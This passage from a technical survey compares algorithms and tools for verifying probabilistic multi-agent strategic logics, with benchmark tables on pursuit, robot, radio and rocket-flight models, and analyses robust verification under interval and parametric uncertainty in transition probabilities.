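- The approximate method uses a numerical optimiser, which follows the slope of the constraints uphill from a starting point. It is fast but may stop at a local maximum.
- The hybrid method runs the optimiser first, then asks Z3 whether a slightly higher value is possible. If so, it searches for the best one.

The lower bound is still safe if the optimiser stops at a local maximum. The distributions it found guarantee the value it returns, apart from rounding errors, and a value that is too low in one round can only lower the values in later rounds.

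Knowing when to stop is harder. Brice and colleagues stop once no value changes by more than 0.0001 in a round, but the values may still be much further than that from their limit. In the guarded door game, if the current value is v, each robot should cross with probability (1 − v)/2, and the next value is ((1 + v)/2)². The values tend to 1, but each round adds only (1 − v)²/4. This increase falls below 0.0001 when v reaches 0.98, after nearly 200 rounds, so the method would stop about 0.02 short of the limit.

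In one test with shared randomness, the approximate method stopped at 0.990 after 100 rounds, while PRISM-games gave 0.999 for the same game. The direct encoding solved only this game, and gave 1.000. Because 0.990 is a lower bound, it proves that the team can exceed 0.98 but doesn't rule out that the team can exceed 0.995.

### Pursuit, robots and radio

The 16 games are of three types. In the pursuit games, two or three agents on a graph must meet at a node before an opponent catches any of them. In the robot games, two robots cross a grid while an opponent controls the wind, and each round has a probability of 1/2 of ending the game in failure. In the radio games, two sensors must send all their packets, and they lose if they collide or if the opponent jams a channel they are using.

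The table gives some of the results for independent randomness, with times in seconds. The last two columns compare the approximate method's value with the value PRISM-games computed for a team with shared randomness.

| Game | States | Transitions | Exact | Hybrid | Approximate | Value found | Value if shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pursuit, 2 agents | 27 | 512 | 4.42 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.290 | 0.500 |
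| pursuit, 2 agents | 125 | 1,331 | 35.21 | 2.06 | 0.27 | 0.348 | 0.999 |
| pursuit, 3 agents | 1,296 | 38,416 | timeout | timeout | 4.38 | 0.173 | 0.999 |
| robots | 16 | 2,000 | 7.86 | 5.35 | 0.56 | 0.274 | 0.324 |
| robots | 144 | 18,000 | timeout | timeout | 6.09 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| radio, 2 channels | 5 | 135 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| radio, 4 channels | 50 | 6,250 | timeout | timeout | 10.24 | 0.024 | 0.032 |

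Of the three methods, only the approximate one finished on every game. For the methods that use Z3, the number of choices in each state seems to matter more than the number of states. The exact method solved the pursuit game with 125 states but not another game with 64 states and 4,096 transitions, on which it completed only one round.

Brice and colleagues describe the approximate values as very close to the exact ones. In the pursuit games that the exact method could solve, the two agree to three decimal places. The agreement is weaker elsewhere, as in the smallest robot game, where the exact value is 0.293 and the approximate method found 0.274.

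One can work out the right answer for the radio games by hand. The sensors don't need shared randomness, because they can agree that the second will wait until the first has sent everything. A sensor that picks one of C channels at random avoids the jammer with probability 1 − 1/C. The largest game has four channels and twelve packets, so the sensors can guarantee a probability of 0.75¹², or about 0.032. According to the last column, they can't do better even with shared randomness. The approximate method found 0.024, about a quarter too low.

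The last column also gives an upper bound for teams that randomise independently, up to PRISM-games' own numerical error, because sharing randomness can't hurt a team. The two programs together can thus bound the true value from both sides. The bounds are 0.113 and 0.115 in a robot game with 36 states. In the largest pursuit game, they are 0.173 and 0.999, too far apart to be much use.

### Winning with probability 1

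Whether a team can win with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, so checking this requires no real numbers. Brice and colleagues translate the question into a formula with true-or-false variables and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. The variables describe the certificate from the previous section, with each state's rank written in binary.

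The SAT method solved all seven pursuit games in the test. On the largest, which has 1,728 states and 97,336 transitions, it took 93.7 seconds with independent randomness and 58.5 seconds with shared randomness. PRISM-games took 42.3 seconds on the same game with shared randomness.

Brice and colleagues' figures show little sign that independent randomness makes the running time grow much faster, although they write that it does. In the game with 1,000 states, the SAT method took 20.5 seconds for independent randomness and 19.9 for shared, and in the game with 512 states, independent randomness was faster. Both settings gave the same answers for all seven games, so the test has no example in which sharing randomness decides whether the team can win with probability 1.

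### Which logics have software?

PRISM-games is the main tool for stochastic games. PRISM's website lists support for turn-based games, games with simultaneous moves, and turn-based games with real-time clocks. The tool's property language is based on rPATL, according to PRISM's *Property Specification*. As of June 2026, the latest version of PRISM-games was 3.2.1, from January 2024. PRISM, the model checker it is built on, reached version 4.11 in October 2026.

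PRISM-games treats each coalition as one player who chooses a joint action, so it would report a value of 1 instead of 1/3 for the two robots at the sliding door. An engineer whose robots can't communicate would get a guarantee that the robots can't fulfill.

According to Brice and colleagues, MCMAS mainly checks yes-or-no properties and statements about what agents know, while EVE and PRISM-Nash look for equilibria. They know of no tool with built-in support for independent randomisation, which a PSL model checker would need because PSL multiplies the agents' separate probabilities. The decision procedure for memoryless PSL has therefore apparently not been implemented. The failure of the direct encoding suggests that passing PSL sentences directly to Z3 would not work either. That encoding had only existential quantifiers and a reachability goal, whereas a PSL sentence can alternate quantifiers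 and contain any LTL formula.

One way to avoid a large search is to guess a strategy and then check it. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose strategies and a model checker to verify them, but their logic has no probabilities.

### A rocket flight

PATL has been applied to real engineering data at least once. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) models Perun, an 11.5-metre suborbital rocket built by the Polish company SpaceForest. Each state records the time since launch and the rocket's velocity, position and orientation. At each step the rocket can continue or disengage its engine. A state counts as good if it is close enough to the planned trajectory, for example within the equivalent of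 about 500 metres.

The transition probabilities are frequencies from test flights and a flight simulator. If the data contain 40 cases of an action in a given state, and 30 of them lead to the same next state, that transition gets probability 0.75.

One property is that the rocket can ensure, with probability at least p, that it is in a good state whenever its engine is disengaged:

⟨⟨Rocket⟩⟩≥p G (disengaged → good).

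Kurpiewski and colleagues checked it for three values of p and four time steps. These are the results for a rocket that observes its exact state:

| Time step | States | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Time for p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1,102 | true | true | false | 0.4 s |
| 0.5 s | 2,209 | true | false | false | 6.7 s |
| 0.2 s | 5,602 | true | true | false | 16.7 s |
| 0.1 s | 11,210 | true | false | false | 3,659 s |

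For p = 0.5, the answer changes with each shorter time step. The rocket is the same in each row, so the changes come from how the model divides up time. The true probability may be near 0.5, but these results don't show whether it is above or below.

Another property was that the rocket can finish its flight in a good state with probability at least p. For p = 0.25, the check took 4.5 seconds with the longest time step and about 17 minutes with steps of 0.2 seconds. With steps of 0.1 seconds, it exceeded the four-hour limit. Without probabilities, the corresponding check on 11,210 states took 0.12 seconds.

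These times are a poor guide to how hard the problem is. The rocket is the only decision-maker in the model, and in this version it sees the exact state, so the system is a Markov decision process (MDP). Linear programming can find the best probability of reaching a target in an MDP in polynomial time, and one calculation would answer the question for every p. The problem is harder in a second version, where the rocket's sensors give only rounded readings. Finding a good memoryless strategy then requires a search, and the check with 0.2-second steps took 30 minutes.

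### When each probability lies in an interval

A frequency of 30 out of 40 doesn't show that the true probability is exactly 0.75. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) therefore replaces each probability with an interval and computes what a coalition can guarantee whatever the true values in those intervals are. The paper adds an imaginary player, called nature, who picks the values that are worst for the coalition.

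In each round of value iteration, the algorithm first finds the worst transition probabilities nature can choose for each joint action. It gives every possible next state its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the states with the lowest values first, up to their maximums. With these probabilities fixed, it solves an ordinary one-step game by linear programming.

Suppose that every river probability other than 0 and 1 may be off by 0.05. If the first company always treats and its neighbour always discharges, nature lowers the chance of rising from normal to high water from 0.5 to 0.45. It also lowers the chance of staying high from 0.75 to 0.70. The company's guarantee for two highs in a row before any low falls from 3/7, about 0.429, to

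0.45 × 0.70 / (1 − 0.45 × 0.30) = 0.315/0.865,

or about 0.364.

He and Parker added this method to PRISM-games and tested it on existing models, with a time limit of two hours. When the coalitions had opposite goals, using intervals roughly doubled the running time at most, and the tool solved models with over two million states and ten million transitions. In a model of a wireless protocol, the interval version was slightly faster because its values converged in fewer iterations.

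Finding equilibria took much longer. In a robot game with 20,450 states, using probability intervals increased the time from 8.6 seconds to 48 minutes. The algorithm has to find a strategy profile that is an equilibrium for every allowed set of probabilities. Such a profile may not exist, even if each set has an equilibrium of its own.

Some of the reported values are puzzling. Another property of the same robot model concerns the first robot's minimum expected cost of reaching a goal. This cost is 13.15 with exact probabilities and 12.84 with intervals. The exact probabilities lie inside the intervals, so the worst-case cost can't be below 13.15. The lower value seems to come from choosing probabilities within the intervals in the robot's favour.

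### Errors that depend on one another

Berthon and colleagues study three kinds of uncertainty for PATL:

- Each transition probability may differ from its stated value by up to ε, independently of the others.
- The probabilities are formulas in a fixed number of unknown parameters.
- The probabilities are formulas in any number of unknown parameters.

The first kind is close to He and Parker's intervals, but it also covers transitions with probability 0 or 1. He and Parker require that an impossible transition remain impossible and that every other transition keep a positive probability. In Berthon and colleagues' version of the river with ε = 0.05, water can drop straight from high to low, which reduces the first company's guarantee a little further. After one high step, the worst case is 0.70 for high water, 0.25 for normal and 0.05 for low, which gives 0.315/0.8875, or about 0.355.

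Parameters can describe errors that are linked. In the uncertain river from the first section, a lone treater raises normal water to high with probability 0.5 + x and keeps high water high with probability 0.75 − x, where x is between 0 and 0.25. If lone treatment works better than expected in normal water, it works worse in high water. The probability of two high steps in a row from normal water is

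(0.5 + x)(0.75 − x) = 0.375 + x(0.25 − x).

The last term is never negative for x from 0 to 0.25, so a company that always treats keeps its guarantee of 0.375 throughout that range. The probability is exactly 0.375 at both ends and peaks at about 0.391 when x = 0.125.

Intervals would lose this link. Both probabilities range from 0.5 to 0.75, so nature could set both to 0.5, although no single x does that. The guarantee would appear to be only 0.25. The same happens for the longer goal, which allows returns to normal water:

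| Description of the uncertainty | High at both of the next two steps | Two highs in a row before any low |
|---|---|---|
| one parameter x | 0.375 | 3/7, about 0.429 |
| separate intervals | 0.25 | 1/3, about 0.333 |

For the longer goal, the probability rises steadily with x, from 3/7 at x = 0 to 0.6 at x = 0.25, so the original river is the worst case. The interval answers are still safe, but they could lead a regulator to reject a strategy that is good enough.

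Berthon and colleagues prove these upper bounds on complexity:

| Uncertainty | Does every strategy reach the target with the required probability? | PATL with bounded memory and partial observation |
|---|---|---|
| up to ε for each probability | polynomial time | Σ₂ᴾ |
| fixed number of parameters | NP ∩ coNP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| any number of parameters | ∀R | Σ₃ᴿ |

The middle column covers a single decision-maker with full observation. ∀R is the counterpart of ∃R for statements that must hold for all real values. The last column repeats the bounds from the complexity section for comparison.

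When errors are independent, nature can choose the worst values for each state and action separately, which keeps the reachability problem easy. A parameter such as x affects several transitions, so nature must choose one value for all of them. If the number of parameters is fixed, an algorithm can still check a guessed worst-case strategy in polynomial time, because real arithmetic is easy with a fixed number of variables. This method doesn't work when the number of parameters is unlimited.

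### Unknown strategies and unknown probabilities

Unknown transition probabilities enter the equations in the same way as unknown strategies. Suppose that the first company treats normal water with probability x_n and high water with probability x_h, while its neighbour always discharges. In the uncertain river, normal water becomes high with probability

x_n(0.5 + x),

and high water stays high with probability x_h(0.75 − x). Both are polynomials, and the equations for the goal's probability don't distinguish between the company's numbers and the unknown x. The difference lies in the quantifiers. The company chooses x_n and x_h, so "there is" introduces them. A robust guarantee has to hold "for all" x, just as it has to hold for all strategies of an opponent.

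As with opponents, the order matters. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and a parameter x is 1 if it is behind the left door and 0 if it is behind the right. For each value of x, some strategy finds the prize with probability 1, but no single strategy does so for both values. An agent that doesn't know x can guarantee a probability of only 1/2.

Berthon and colleagues say they aim to find strategies that succeed despite the uncertainty, which requires one strategy that works for every x. But their formal definition evaluates the PATL formula separately for each set of parameter values. Read literally, it lets the coalition choose a different strategy for each set, so the prize would count as certain. The class Σ₃ᴿ fits the stated aim better because its sentences begin with "there is", which can introduce the strategy before "for all" introduces the parameters.
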